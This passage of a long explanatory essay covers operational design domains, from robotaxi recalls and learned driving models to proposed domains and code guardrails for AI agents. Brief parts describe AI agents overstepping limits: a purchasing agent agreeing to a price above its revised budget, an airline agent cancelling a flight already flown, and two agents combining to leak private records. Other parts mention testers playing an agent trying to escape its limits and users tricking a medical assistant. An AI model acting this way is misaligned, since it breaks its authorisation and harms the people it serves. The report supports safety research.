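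Few developers would have listed this sequence of events in advance. But the dangerous assumption, that moving to the side of the road after a crash is safer than staying put, was a general one. The minimal risk manoeuvre that Cruise's car performed made the pedestrian's injuries worse. Even without foreseeing a pedestrian thrown from another car, a developer could have asked how the taxi would know that nobody was underneath it.

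California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. According to the California State Assembly, the suspension covered Cruise's permits to deploy and to test driverless cars. The suspension went much further than the Waymo order of November 2026.

### What removing freeways can achieve

Waymo has often narrowed its domain because a software fix was not ready. In an earlier recall, over flooded roads, it tightened weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy, which had reached every affected car by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. The table lists five of the company's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

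| Recall | Dangerous behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | moving off while the bus still required traffic to wait | software that gives priority to waiting |
| Flooded roads | driving into floodwater | at first, tighter weather limits and new maps |
| Freeway work zones | driving past closure signs or between cones | better recognition, new priorities, lower speed |
| Closed freeway lanes | entering a closed lane and continuing | at first, no freeways |
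| Hand signals | not staying stopped | updated software |

Restricting the domain worked best for freeways. The company can exclude them from route planning within hours, without understanding why its cars enter closed lanes or relying on the cars to recognise a cone or a patrol car.

The tighter weather limits were less effective because street flooding is temporary, unlike the fixed features on a map. Taxis got stuck in San Francisco's floods in November, seven months after the limits took effect.

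Roadworks and officers directing traffic are also common on the streets that remain in the domain. The danger there is usually smaller because the cars are slower. With one second to react and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car needs about 114 m to stop from 65 mph but only 24 m from 25 mph. But city streets have pedestrians, and a taxi barred from freeways drives further on those streets. A trip that once took ten miles of freeway may now pass dozens of junctions, several schools and a few holes in the road. Removing freeways therefore reduces one kind of exposure but increases others, and could make the service more or less safe overall.

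A narrower domain also creates new situations. Hogan asks what a taxi should do if the police direct it along a detour that leads onto a freeway, where it is not allowed to drive. Following the detour would take it outside its domain, but refusing would mean disobeying a lawful instruction and probably blocking the road. This problem did not exist while the taxis could use freeways. Now that someone has thought of it, Waymo's engineers can prepare for it, for example by having the car request help before it reaches the ramp.

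To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the department has given no timetable. The earlier arithmetic gives an idea of how much driving might be needed. The 11 closed-lane events between 1 October and 9 November amount to 0.275 a day. To show with 95% confidence that new software had cut the rate to at most a tenth of that, the same fleet would need about

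3 / 0.0275 ≈ 109 days

on the freeways without a single event, and more if events still came in clusters.

Waymo cannot run that test, because its driverless cars are no longer on the freeways and its smaller number of test cars would take much longer to cover the same distance. It can instead send the test cars to roadworks, where each mile would provide far more relevant experience. That should work well for closures with cones and signs, which are common in California. Waymo would learn about traffic breaks only slowly this way, and it could not learn about methods the police have yet to improvise.

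## Do learned driving models cope better with rare situations?

In tests on recorded driving, models plan better in rare situations if their training includes explanations of what is happening. There is little evidence that they can handle situations unlike any in their training. On public roads, Waymo and Tesla still confine their driverless taxis to fixed areas, and Wayve keeps a driver at the wheel.

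The hope is that a car could work out what to do in a situation nobody had listed, so developers would have less need for narrow domains and long scenario catalogues. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that rare events call for better reasoning rather than more data. For example, if a ball rolls into the street, the car should infer that a child may follow, and slow down before one is visible.

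### One network instead of several modules

A traditional driving system is a chain of modules. A perception module turns sensor readings into a list of objects, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes. Engineers can inspect the output of every module. But each module receives only what the previous one passes on, and Yu and colleagues consider the resulting loss of information a fundamental limitation. In Koopman's example of a hand on a stop sign, the perception module's list might contain a sign and a pedestrian but not whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

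An *end-to-end* model replaces the chain with one neural network that turns sensor readings directly into a path or steering commands. Developers mostly train it to imitate recorded human driving. It can use any detail in the image, including the foot of the pole, even if no engineer thought of it, but it learns to only if that detail made a difference in the training data. Engineers also have no list of objects to check when the car makes a mistake.

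A *vision-language model* learns from images and text on a wide range of subjects, so it may have learned what a traffic officer does without any driving data. A *vision-language-action model* also produces a path for the car. Yu and colleagues think these models' reasoning could settle conflicts between instructions. If an officer signals a car to stop at a green light, the officer takes priority over the light, which takes priority over the map. Engineers could write that ranking into ordinary software, but recognising that the person is an officer and that the gesture applies to this car is harder.

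These models also have their own failure modes. Yu and colleagues warn that a model may report a traffic light that does not exist or propose a lane change that the car cannot physically make. It may also reason too slowly to control the car within milliseconds, a problem they regard as unresolved.

Waymo tries to get around this by combining several systems, as described in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A vision-language model supplies hints about difficult scenes, such as an officer's hand signals at a crash. It is too slow to control the car and is poor at spatial reasoning, so faster networks handle the real-time driving. A separate safety system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

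Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had found purely end-to-end systems not safe enough for a service of its size. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies using the end-to-end approach, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour its head start.

A separate check helps only with dangers it can detect. If the checking system also fails to recognise that a lane is closed, it will find no rule broken by a path between two cones. In November, less than three months after Waymo described using hints about hand signals, one of its taxis mishandled the police traffic break.

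### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

Learned models can also produce rare situations for training and testing. A *world model* is a network that generates what the sensors would record next, depending on what the car does. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments.

Genie 3 learned from a large, varied collection of videos. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, further training lets Waymo's version generate laser-scanner readings as well as camera images. It can therefore simulate things the fleet has never encountered, including an elephant, a tornado, a flooded residential area, and snow on a road lined with palm trees.

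The simulation also has to respond to the car's actions. In a replayed recording, the other vehicles repeat their original movements even if the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did. Waymo instead uses *closed-loop* simulation, in which other traffic reacts, so the driving model can learn from the consequences of its own manoeuvres.

This is an advance on simulators that contain only scenes engineers built by hand. But someone still has to request each rare scene, such as one with an elephant, or find a way to make the software search for scenes nobody has requested. A model trained on video may also learn what a flooded street looks like without learning how deep the water is or when a car will float. Waymo announced its model in February 2026, and its taxis still got stuck in San Francisco's floods in November.

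### The nuReasoning benchmark

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand rare situations and plan a path through them. It used 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, from the robotaxi developer Motional's driving logs in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of candidate clips from 1 to 10, and people reviewed those that scored at least 5. A clip qualified only if something unusual had changed how the car drove.

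The annotations cover the positions and movements of objects, the reasons for the car's decision, and what might have happened if it had acted differently. Gemini models drafted many of the annotations, and people corrected them. The researchers then asked several models 16,437 questions. The table compares Gemini with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, before and after training on the dataset.

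| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen before training | Qwen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where things are (multiple choice) | 69.2% | 47.9% | 93.3% |
| How things are moving (multiple choice) | 72.9% | 74.9% | 92.5% |
| What the car should do (multiple choice) | 54.9% | 44.9% | 74.4% |
| What would follow from another action (multiple choice) | 38.3% | 47.2% | 83.4% |
| Exact position | 2.4% | 0.3% | 52.2% |
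| Path over the next five seconds, to within 1 m on average | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

An even smaller Qwen model achieved the best score on what the car should do, 78.4%. These gains are large, but they do not suggest that broad general knowledge can replace driving experience, because Gemini, which was not trained on the dataset, did much worse than small models that were. Even the trained models almost never predicted a path accurately.

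Huang and colleagues also tested planning. Each model proposed a path for the next five seconds, which received the score

*s*<sub>collision</sub> × *s*<sub>road</sub> × (0.3 *s*<sub>progress</sub> + 0.2 *s*<sub>comfort</sub> + 0.5 *s*<sub>human</sub>).

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the final score is out of 100. The first two parts measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions and whether it stays on the drivable road. If either is zero, the whole score is zero. The last part measures how closely the path resembles the recorded one. An otherwise perfect path that scores 0.5 for resemblance gets 75, even if it is just as safe as the recorded path.

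The researchers' own vision-language-action model, nuVLA, scored 64.98 when they trained it only to plan. Adding all three kinds of annotation raised this to 73.09, the best result, and reduced the average distance from the recorded path from 1.94 m to 1.56 m. Its collision score was 96.25 out of 100, so it lost points for a collision in at least one clip in 27. That would be a terrible rate on the road, even though these clips were deliberately difficult.

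NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 scored lowest, at 50.45, but the comparison is uneven because it was the only planning model not trained on nuReasoning. Its collision score, 90.26, was about the same as those of two planners that had trained on the data. Most of the gap in its overall score came from a lower score for resemblance to the recorded driving.

nuVLA did not benefit from reasoning during the drive. A version that wrote out its reasoning before choosing a path scored 70.23 and took 1.71 seconds per decision, while a comparable version without written reasoning scored 70.91 and took 0.20 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 24 m in 1.71 seconds and 3 m in 0.20 seconds. Training on explanations helped the model, but there is no sign that it worked out answers to new problems while driving. A larger model might gain more from doing so.

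The coverage of the training data also seemed to matter. When the researchers limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, the best planning score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, but this also reduced the total amount of data, so they could not tell which change was responsible. A version of nuVLA trained on a different driving dataset scored 52.63 on nuReasoning, more than 12 points below the version trained on nuReasoning for planning alone.

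These tests are weak evidence of how a model handles unforeseen situations, because the clips come from predefined categories such as work zones, and training and test clips come from the same cities. Other road users also follow their recorded movements whatever the model does, so it cannot cause another driver to brake, and it never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. A good score therefore does not show that the model could complete a trip safely.

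### Why more data may help less and less

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an article by two professors, argues that end-to-end learning becomes very inefficient for rare events. Mobileye, the driving-technology company that published the article, has an interest in this conclusion, and the article ends by recommending an account of the company's own solution.

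The argument begins with the fact that ordinary driving often has several right answers. A driver behind a slow lorry may overtake or wait, but the recording contains only one choice. Each such example therefore pushes the network's settings in a partly random direction. Over *T* training examples, these random pushes add up to noise of about √(*T* / *d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input. Useful information about an event with probability *p* grows as *pT*. The ratio of signal to noise is then

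*pT* / √(*T* / *d*) = *p* √(*Td*),

and the network learns the event reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

*T* ≳ 1 / (*d* *p*²).

An event that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data. With *d* = 10,000, an event that makes up one example in a million needs about 100 million examples, in which it occurs 100 times. If it makes up one in ten million, it needs 10 billion examples, in which it occurs 1,000 times. Developers then need ten times as many occurrences, and each takes ten times as many examples to find.

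Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive this for a network with one hidden layer and conjecture that deeper networks would do worse. Their most extreme estimate is that a hundredfold reduction in error could take 10<sup>20</sup> times as much data. They assume that error falls in proportion to *T*<sup>−0.1</sup>, where *T* is the amount of data, a rate they attribute to language models. But for a tail like that of natural language, their formula gives *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>, which would require 10<sup>8</sup> times as much data. That is still impractical, but the two estimates differ by a factor of a trillion, so the result depends heavily on the weight of the tail, which nobody has measured for driving.

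Developers can also avoid much of the problem by changing the mixture of training data, either by selecting difficult clips or by generating scenes with a world model. Under the formula, making a rare event ten times more common reduces the number of examples needed to a hundredth. The argument is therefore strongest against collecting more ordinary driving data, and against expecting a model to learn events that developers can neither find in their logs nor think to simulate.

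Koopman argues that developers may find a dangerous behaviour and still be unable to train it away. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain but bad behaviour harder to correct, because engineers must work out which examples will change it. He calls the link speculation, and his evidence is a failed attempt to improve Waymo's response to school buses with more data. Waymo, however, says it does not rely on a pure end-to-end system. The case therefore suggests that retraining can fail in large learned systems generally, but it does not show that modular systems are easier to correct.

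### Have companies dropped their limits?

If learned models could handle any situation, their developers should be able to start service in new cities with little preparation, and eventually operate without the boundaries of an operational design domain.

Waymo has expanded quickly but still prepares each place before launching there. Its driverless service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In Germany, it planned to begin by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*). Waymo considers detailed maps useful partly because they speed up this preparation. Its expansion is good evidence that the method works in many cities, but it doesn't show that a model can manage without the preparation.

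Tesla is the more direct test because it relies on cameras and an end-to-end model. *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026) reports that in November Tesla opened a robotaxi zone of about 274 square miles in San Antonio, where Waymo's covered 59. A zone's size is little indication of how much driving takes place in it, so this is weak evidence that Tesla needs less preparation. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had only 34 cars for its enlarged Houston zone. According to *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026), the creator of an independent tracking site found that the Houston map included places the taxis would not serve.

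By the end of September, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million km, or 2 million miles, without a driver, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. Waymo had driven more than 200 million. Tesla's total was only about half of the 3.9 million injury-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires, so it would have been too low even if there had been no injuries. But Tesla's mileage was growing fast and may soon reach that threshold.

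Tesla's customers use a related system much more widely, but have to supervise it. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions and was available in nine European Union countries, where cars had driven more than 160 million km with it. Those kilometres help Tesla find rare situations, but they are weaker evidence about driverless cars, because an attentive driver may prevent crashes the software would have caused.

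Wayve's service in London also depends on a human driver as the fallback. It began with Uber on 3 September, and Wayve (2026) calls it the first autonomous ride-hailing service in the UK. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial with a licensed driver at the wheel. The cars may travel throughout London except to its airports, which is a wide area for a new service.

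So far, these companies have let their cars drive across wide areas only with a person supervising, and have run driverless cars only within a boundary. A company may set a boundary because it lacks a permit, enough cars or the staff to recover them, so the boundary does not prove that the model would fail outside it. But it means that nobody has yet tested the stronger claim with passengers in driverless cars.

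Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company's robotaxi software would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If Tesla lets those cars drive unsupervised outside its taxi zones, they will encounter streets that no one at the company has prepared them for.

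## What would an operational design domain for an AI agent contain?

An operational design domain for an AI agent would list the tasks it may perform, the people it may act for, the tools and data it may use, the conditions in which it may act, and how much it may do before a person checks its work. Researchers have proposed several such descriptions since 2023 but have tested only parts of them.

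In an AI agent, a language model works towards a goal by choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool such as a database or web browser, and using the result to choose the next one. The automotive taxonomy of scenery, weather and traffic does little to describe such a system, so each proposal needs its own list of attributes.

### Certifying a particular use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes extending operational design domains from cars to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without a stated domain, because the model has too many possible uses, each with its own risks.

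Khlaaf compares AI models to aircraft. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no standard way to certify a "generic" aircraft for every purpose. Khlaaf thinks developers should likewise assess a model separately for each intended application, instead of first trying to evaluate it for every conceivable task.

This is a good argument for narrower assessments, but the analogy is imperfect. A certified airliner cannot become another kind of aircraft, whereas a model sold as a customer-service assistant may still write software if a customer asks. Aviation regulators also certify engines separately from the aircraft that use them, which suggests that some evidence about a model could carry over from one application to another.

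Khlaaf divides the domain into five categories.

| Category | What the assessor considers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | the field in which people use the system | health, law, finance |
| Users | everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses | customers, data labellers, a person who approves decisions |
| Vector | the part of the system through which harm can arise | training data, source code, sensors, interfaces |
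| Protected characteristics | groups that may suffer more of the harm | age, disability, race |
| Assets | what the organisation could lose or damage | data, money, staff |

Assessors choose an application, go through combinations of the other categories, and write down the hazards they think of. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is health, the vector is training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin cancer classifier is more likely to miss cancers on darker skin because its training data contains too few images of darker skin. The assessors rate the hazard's severity and frequency, propose remedies, and rate it again once the remedies are in place.

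Another example is a data labeller who is distressed by reading hateful material about their own gender identity. That harm happens before anyone uses the finished system, so Khlaaf's domain covers much more than a system's operating conditions.

In practice, these categories work more like Koopman and Fratrik's list of things to consider than like a boundary. A hospital could not reasonably solve the classifier's problem by excluding patients of one race, and would need better data. The categories also produce many combinations, since 16 kinds of user, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset make 2,128 for a single application, before the assessor considers any vectors.

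Khlaaf supports the proposal with worked examples but does not test it, and leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard. The categories date from March 2023, and none specifically covers the actions an agent may take.

### Domains for components in aviation

Aviation regulators in Europe are already applying the concept to machine learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes an *operational domain* from an *operational design domain*. In aviation, the operational domain belongs to the system as a whole, while the machine-learning component inside it has its own operational design domain. (Shakeri uses "operational domain" differently, for the world in which vehicles move.)

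For example, a drone's operational domain might be daytime flights over farmland. The domain of the neural network that detects obstacles would also need to specify a minimum level of light and a range of altitudes, because the ground looks different from higher up.

In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes linking such a domain to the training data. Developers first write the domain as a set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's possible movements, those of other objects, and the surroundings. They then match every recording in the dataset to the scenarios it shows. A scenario without recordings is a gap in the data, and recordings that match no scenario may be unnecessary. Rabe plans to test the method on three driving datasets, but so far supports its benefits mostly with argument.

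EASA's guidance lists 72 objectives for approving machine-learning systems, according to Rabe. But Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that the guidance gives developers little help in defining the two domains or tracing one to the other. EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), these cover AI that assists people or works together with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

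This approach suits a component that one company trains for one job. It would be much harder to apply to an agent built on another company's language model, because the agent's developer usually cannot inspect the training data.

### A care robot and its three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define an agent's domain as a certified subset of the states of the world it might encounter. If *W* is the set of all those states, the domain satisfies

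*W*<sub>ODD</sub> ⊆ *W*.

They describe each state along five dimensions, which the table illustrates for a robot in a home for elderly people.

| Dimension | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | the layout of the rooms, obstacles |
| Perceptual | working sensors, enough light |
| Contextual | time of day, how many people are about |
| Governance | who may authorise the robot, which areas its policies cover |
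| Social | privacy, tasks reserved for certain staff |

The physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions follow ISO 34503. Bensalem and colleagues added governance and social context because an institution may forbid something the robot could do safely. For example, a hospital may keep a robot out of a crowded corridor at certain hours even if the robot could cross it safely.

Inside the domain, an *autonomy envelope* determines how freely the agent may act. It consists of a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and tools, and a *horizon*, the furthest the agent may go before a checkpoint. The envelope shrinks when conditions worsen, like the restricted operational domain of a car with a damaged sensor.

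In the main example, a caregiver asks the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. A language model writes the plan, and three layers of software check it.

- The *user layer* examines the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, enters a room during rest hours, or takes a running camera through a bathroom.
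- The *operational layer* compares current conditions with the domain. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer cancels that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it lowers the robot's speed limit.
- The *functional layer* controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water. In Room 18 someone has moved the furniture, so this layer sends an updated map of obstacles to the operational layer, and the plan may have to change.

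Each check needs information that was not available earlier. Nobody can tell from the plan that Room 15 is closed today, or from the conditions at the start that a resident will step into the corridor. Bensalem and colleagues also offer a proof that three layers are the minimum. But the proof assumes that developers must certify each kind of safety at its own stage, so much of the conclusion is already in the premises.

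### How the layers' probabilities combine

The probability that the whole system is safe is

*P*(safe) = *p*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>O|U</sub> × *p*<sub>F|OU</sub>.

Here *p*<sub>U</sub> is the probability that the user layer does its job. The second factor is the probability that the operational layer does its job when the user layer has, and the third is the probability that the functional layer does its job when both of the others have. With the illustrative values that Bensalem and colleagues choose,

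0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857,

so about one plan in seven would still go wrong somewhere. Better layers elsewhere cannot make up for a weak one. With these figures, the system could never be more than 94% safe unless the operational layer improved. To go wrong only once in 1,000 plans, each layer could fail only about once in 3,000.

Developers may know each layer's overall success rate but not how the failures overlap. If the rates are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the worst case is that the failures never coincide. In that case 5% + 10% + 8% = 23% of plans go wrong, so at least 77% are safe.

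Bensalem and colleagues propose raising this minimum by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together. With a probability of 0.02 for each of the three pairs, they get 0.77 + 0.06 = 0.83. This is an upper bound, though they call it a lower bound. The formula counts a plan as safe when all three layers fail at once, so its result is slightly higher than their exact figure of 0.826. The gap would grow if all three layers often failed together, as they might if they relied on the same language model.

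The probabilities were chosen with published results for similar components in mind, without running any experiments. Measuring the real values would be difficult because each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, so the observations are not independent, and because developers would have to measure again whenever they changed the model. The functional layer also suits robots better than office software, which has no speed or arm force to limit.

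### A certificate for business agents

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes an *agent operational envelope* for companies in regulated industries. The envelope has five parts, which the paper illustrates with an agent that looks for money laundering at a US financial company.

| Part | The example agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | flag suspicious activity, file official reports, refer cases to a person |
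| Subject area | money laundering, identity checks, sanctions |
| Safety properties | never tell customers that the company has reported them as suspicious |
| Governance constraints | the relevant US financial regulations |
| Autonomy | acts alone within its limits and asks when unsure |

The agent is not allowed to trade or approve loans. Autonomy has four levels, unrelated to the levels used for cars. An agent at the lowest level only makes suggestions, and one at the highest acts alone and reports afterwards. Tuan and Sanyal want agents with more autonomy to face more tests and a higher pass mark.

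Before deployment, the developer would test the agent in simulated scenarios and issue a *trust certificate* containing the envelope, the scenarios, the results, a verdict, the date and a digital signature. An agent that passed at least 95% of the scenarios would be ready for deployment, one that passed 80% to 95% would need a person's approval, and one that scored lower could not be deployed.

The signature would tie the certificate to one version of the agent's code, its language model and the rules used in testing, and any change would make it invalid. This deals with Koopman's objection that software updates undermine earlier evidence, but a company that updated its agent every week would have to repeat the tests each time.

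A 95% pass mark is also poorly suited to safety properties that must always hold. Each set of tests in Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study had 30 scenarios, so an agent that failed one would score 96.7% and be approved, even if its mistake was to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report. By the reasoning behind the mileage formula, even passing all 30 would show with 95% confidence only that the agent fails in fewer than about 10% of such scenarios.

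The pilot compared ways to generate scenarios and did not test whether certificates make agents safer. Tuan and Sanyal gave a language model a structured description of an industry's rules and had it write scenarios. These covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% when the model worked from a list of customer types. A plain request covered about 41%, and the structured description's advantage over it could have been due to chance. The structured description also did not significantly improve the detection of planted faults.

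A certificate is supposed to require 95% coverage, about twice what the pilot achieved. No agent in the pilot reached the score required for approval. The software that would block uncertified agents is still only a design. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform used in the study.

Tuan and Sanyal also describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent checked new customers against sanctions lists. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list, because a rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accents. Checking names was the agent's assigned task, so it failed inside its domain, as a driverless taxi does when it misses a pedestrian on a permitted street.

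### Comparing the lists

The proposals restrict different things, and none of them covers everything.

| | Khlaaf | Bensalem and colleagues | Tuan and Sanyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | application | the user's request | subject area |
| People | users and others affected | authorised users, people nearby | not a separate part |
| Actions and tools | not a separate category | permitted actions and tools | permitted actions |
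| Surroundings | not a separate category | physical, perceptual and contextual conditions | not a separate part |
| Rules | not a separate category | governance and social context | safety properties and regulations |
| Independence | the role of the person who supervises | autonomy level and horizon | four autonomy levels |
| Evidence | worked examples | illustrative calculations | a test of scenario generation |

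A developer could combine them. Here is a short domain for an imaginary airline assistant.

| Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Tasks | changing and cancelling bookings |
| People | the passenger named on the booking, after an identity check |
| Tools | look up a booking, change it, cancel it, refund up to $500 |
| Conditions | the flight has not departed, and the booking database is working |
| Horizon | 20 actions, after which a member of staff takes over |
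| Compensation | only if the passenger explicitly asks for it |
| Any other task, person or tool | excluded |

The assistant is inside its domain if a passenger wants to cancel tomorrow's flight and get $200 back, but outside it if the flight left an hour ago. The software can tell which case applies from the database, which is much easier than estimating how slippery a road is. But if a passenger says, "You made me miss a funeral. What are you going to do about it?", it is unclear whether this counts as explicitly asking for compensation, and the software can't look up the answer in a database.

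The last line of the table is more useful for the assistant than a similar line would be for a taxi, because the assistant cannot use a tool that its developer never connected. An unforeseen object can appear on the road even if the taxi's domain excludes it. The assistant may still receive an unforeseen request or use a permitted tool in a harmful way.

### Which limits can ordinary code enforce?

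Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested how much of such a domain they could enforce with ordinary software checks, which they call *symbolic guardrails*. For example, before the agent cancels a ticket, a line of code can check that the ticket belongs to the person making the request. Having another language model judge the agent's actions instead makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out.

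In a review of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents, 61% gave the agent no explicit safety or security rules, and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five benchmarks had precise rules that applied to all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job.

Hong and colleagues then examined the rules for three such agents: an airline assistant in τ²-Bench, a voice assistant for cars in CAR-bench, and a medical records assistant in MedAgentBench. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they generated one with language models. They set aside statements that were not enforceable rules for the agent's behaviour, such as background information. They found that code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%, and that all but five of these needed only simple checks.

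Code could not enforce rules about tone, rules against making things up, some rules about the order of a conversation, or rules that require common sense, such as the airline's rule about compensation. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing that rule with a cruder one that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A computer can check this reliably, but many customers with a fair claim would never think to send that reply.

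The researchers also ran the agents with and without guardrails. Every agent had the full list of rules in its instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Rules that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Task success, no guardrails | Task success, guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
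| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Agents completed more tasks successfully with the guardrails in every comparison, though the gains on τ²-Bench, which had only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the guardrails helped because a blocked agent receives an error message that explains the problem, so it can try something else instead of finishing the task wrongly.

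With guardrails, violations fell to zero, even when simulated users tried to trick the medical assistant into breaking the rules. Without guardrails, the assistant broke a rule in 62% of those tasks. The zero is less impressive than it looks because the same checks that blocked violations also defined what counted as one. It excludes rules that code cannot enforce and ten medical rules that the researchers left out because they needed a medical expert to fill in the details. The result is strong evidence that code can enforce precise rules, but not that the agents were safe in every other way.

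Even without guardrails, the choice of tools also affected how often the medical assistant broke rules. It broke a rule in 39% of tasks when it had two general tools for reading and writing records, and in 23% when it had eight specific tools. Task success also fell with the specific tools, from 64% to 59%.

### Narrow agents for simple tasks

A company's agent may also have to deal with strangers' agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise companies to assume that any such agent may be hostile. A company can then "lock down" its own agent's scope, or give it broad freedom and rely on shared systems for checking identities and reputations. Those systems are still immature.

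Reid and colleagues recommend the narrow option for straightforward tasks that need a little more flexibility than traditional software offers, such as helping customers choose from a catalogue or extracting the details from an insurance claim. The company would limit the agent's tools, give it narrow goals and a standard procedure, and require a fixed format for anything it passes to another agent. Testers would then play the part of a hostile agent, or of the company's own model trying to escape its limits. These restrictions remove much of what makes a general-purpose agent attractive. Reid and colleagues based their advice on analysis and consultation with industry, and did not test it.

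They also advise companies to consider what their agents can do together. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone, and another can send emails but cannot read the records. Each domain looks safe when reviewed separately, but if the first agent can pass text to the second, together they can send private data to a stranger.

An agent's limits can also change while it is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer equipment. During several days of negotiation, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000, the intended amount. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A taxi has the same problem when a crew closes a lane after the taxi has set off. The purchasing agent's problem is easier to fix because the agent can check its authority again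 just before it commits to the deal, and the marketplace can allow a cooling-off period in which the company may cancel.

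## Can a general-purpose AI agent be kept inside a restricted domain?

A company can restrict a general-purpose AI model by building a narrow product around it and connecting only the tools the product needs. This works much less well for an agent with internet access and a *command line*, a text interface for running programs on a computer.

Hong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A *domain-specific* agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them. For example, an airline's customer-service agent may look up tickets and issue refunds but not browse the internet or run code. A *general-purpose* agent, such as Claude Code or ChatGPT's agent mode, accepts an open-ended range of tasks and has broadly useful tools. Both could run on the same language model.

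Five features of driving make it practical to restrict a taxi. The table compares a taxi with a refund agent that has three tools and a coding agent that has a command line and internet access.

| Feature | Driverless taxi | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary that software can measure | position and speed, but not the meaning of a gesture | booking, passenger and amount | files and network addresses, but not the purpose of a command |
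| Limited actions | steer, accelerate, brake, signal | look up, cancel, refund | almost anything the computer can do |
| Safe way to stop | usually, though a stopped car can block traffic | hand the conversation to staff | no new commands, but earlier changes remain |
| Unit of exposure | miles | refund requests | none that fits every task |
| Authority that can shrink the domain | the company and regulators | the company | the company, within its own systems |

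### A boundary that software can measure

The refund agent has a clearer boundary than the taxi because its software can look up bookings and prices in a database. This boundary helps only if ordinary code, rather than the model, checks the limit. Hong and colleagues found that an airline agent in the benchmark τ²-Bench could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken. The agent's instructions prohibited this, but no code enforced the rule.

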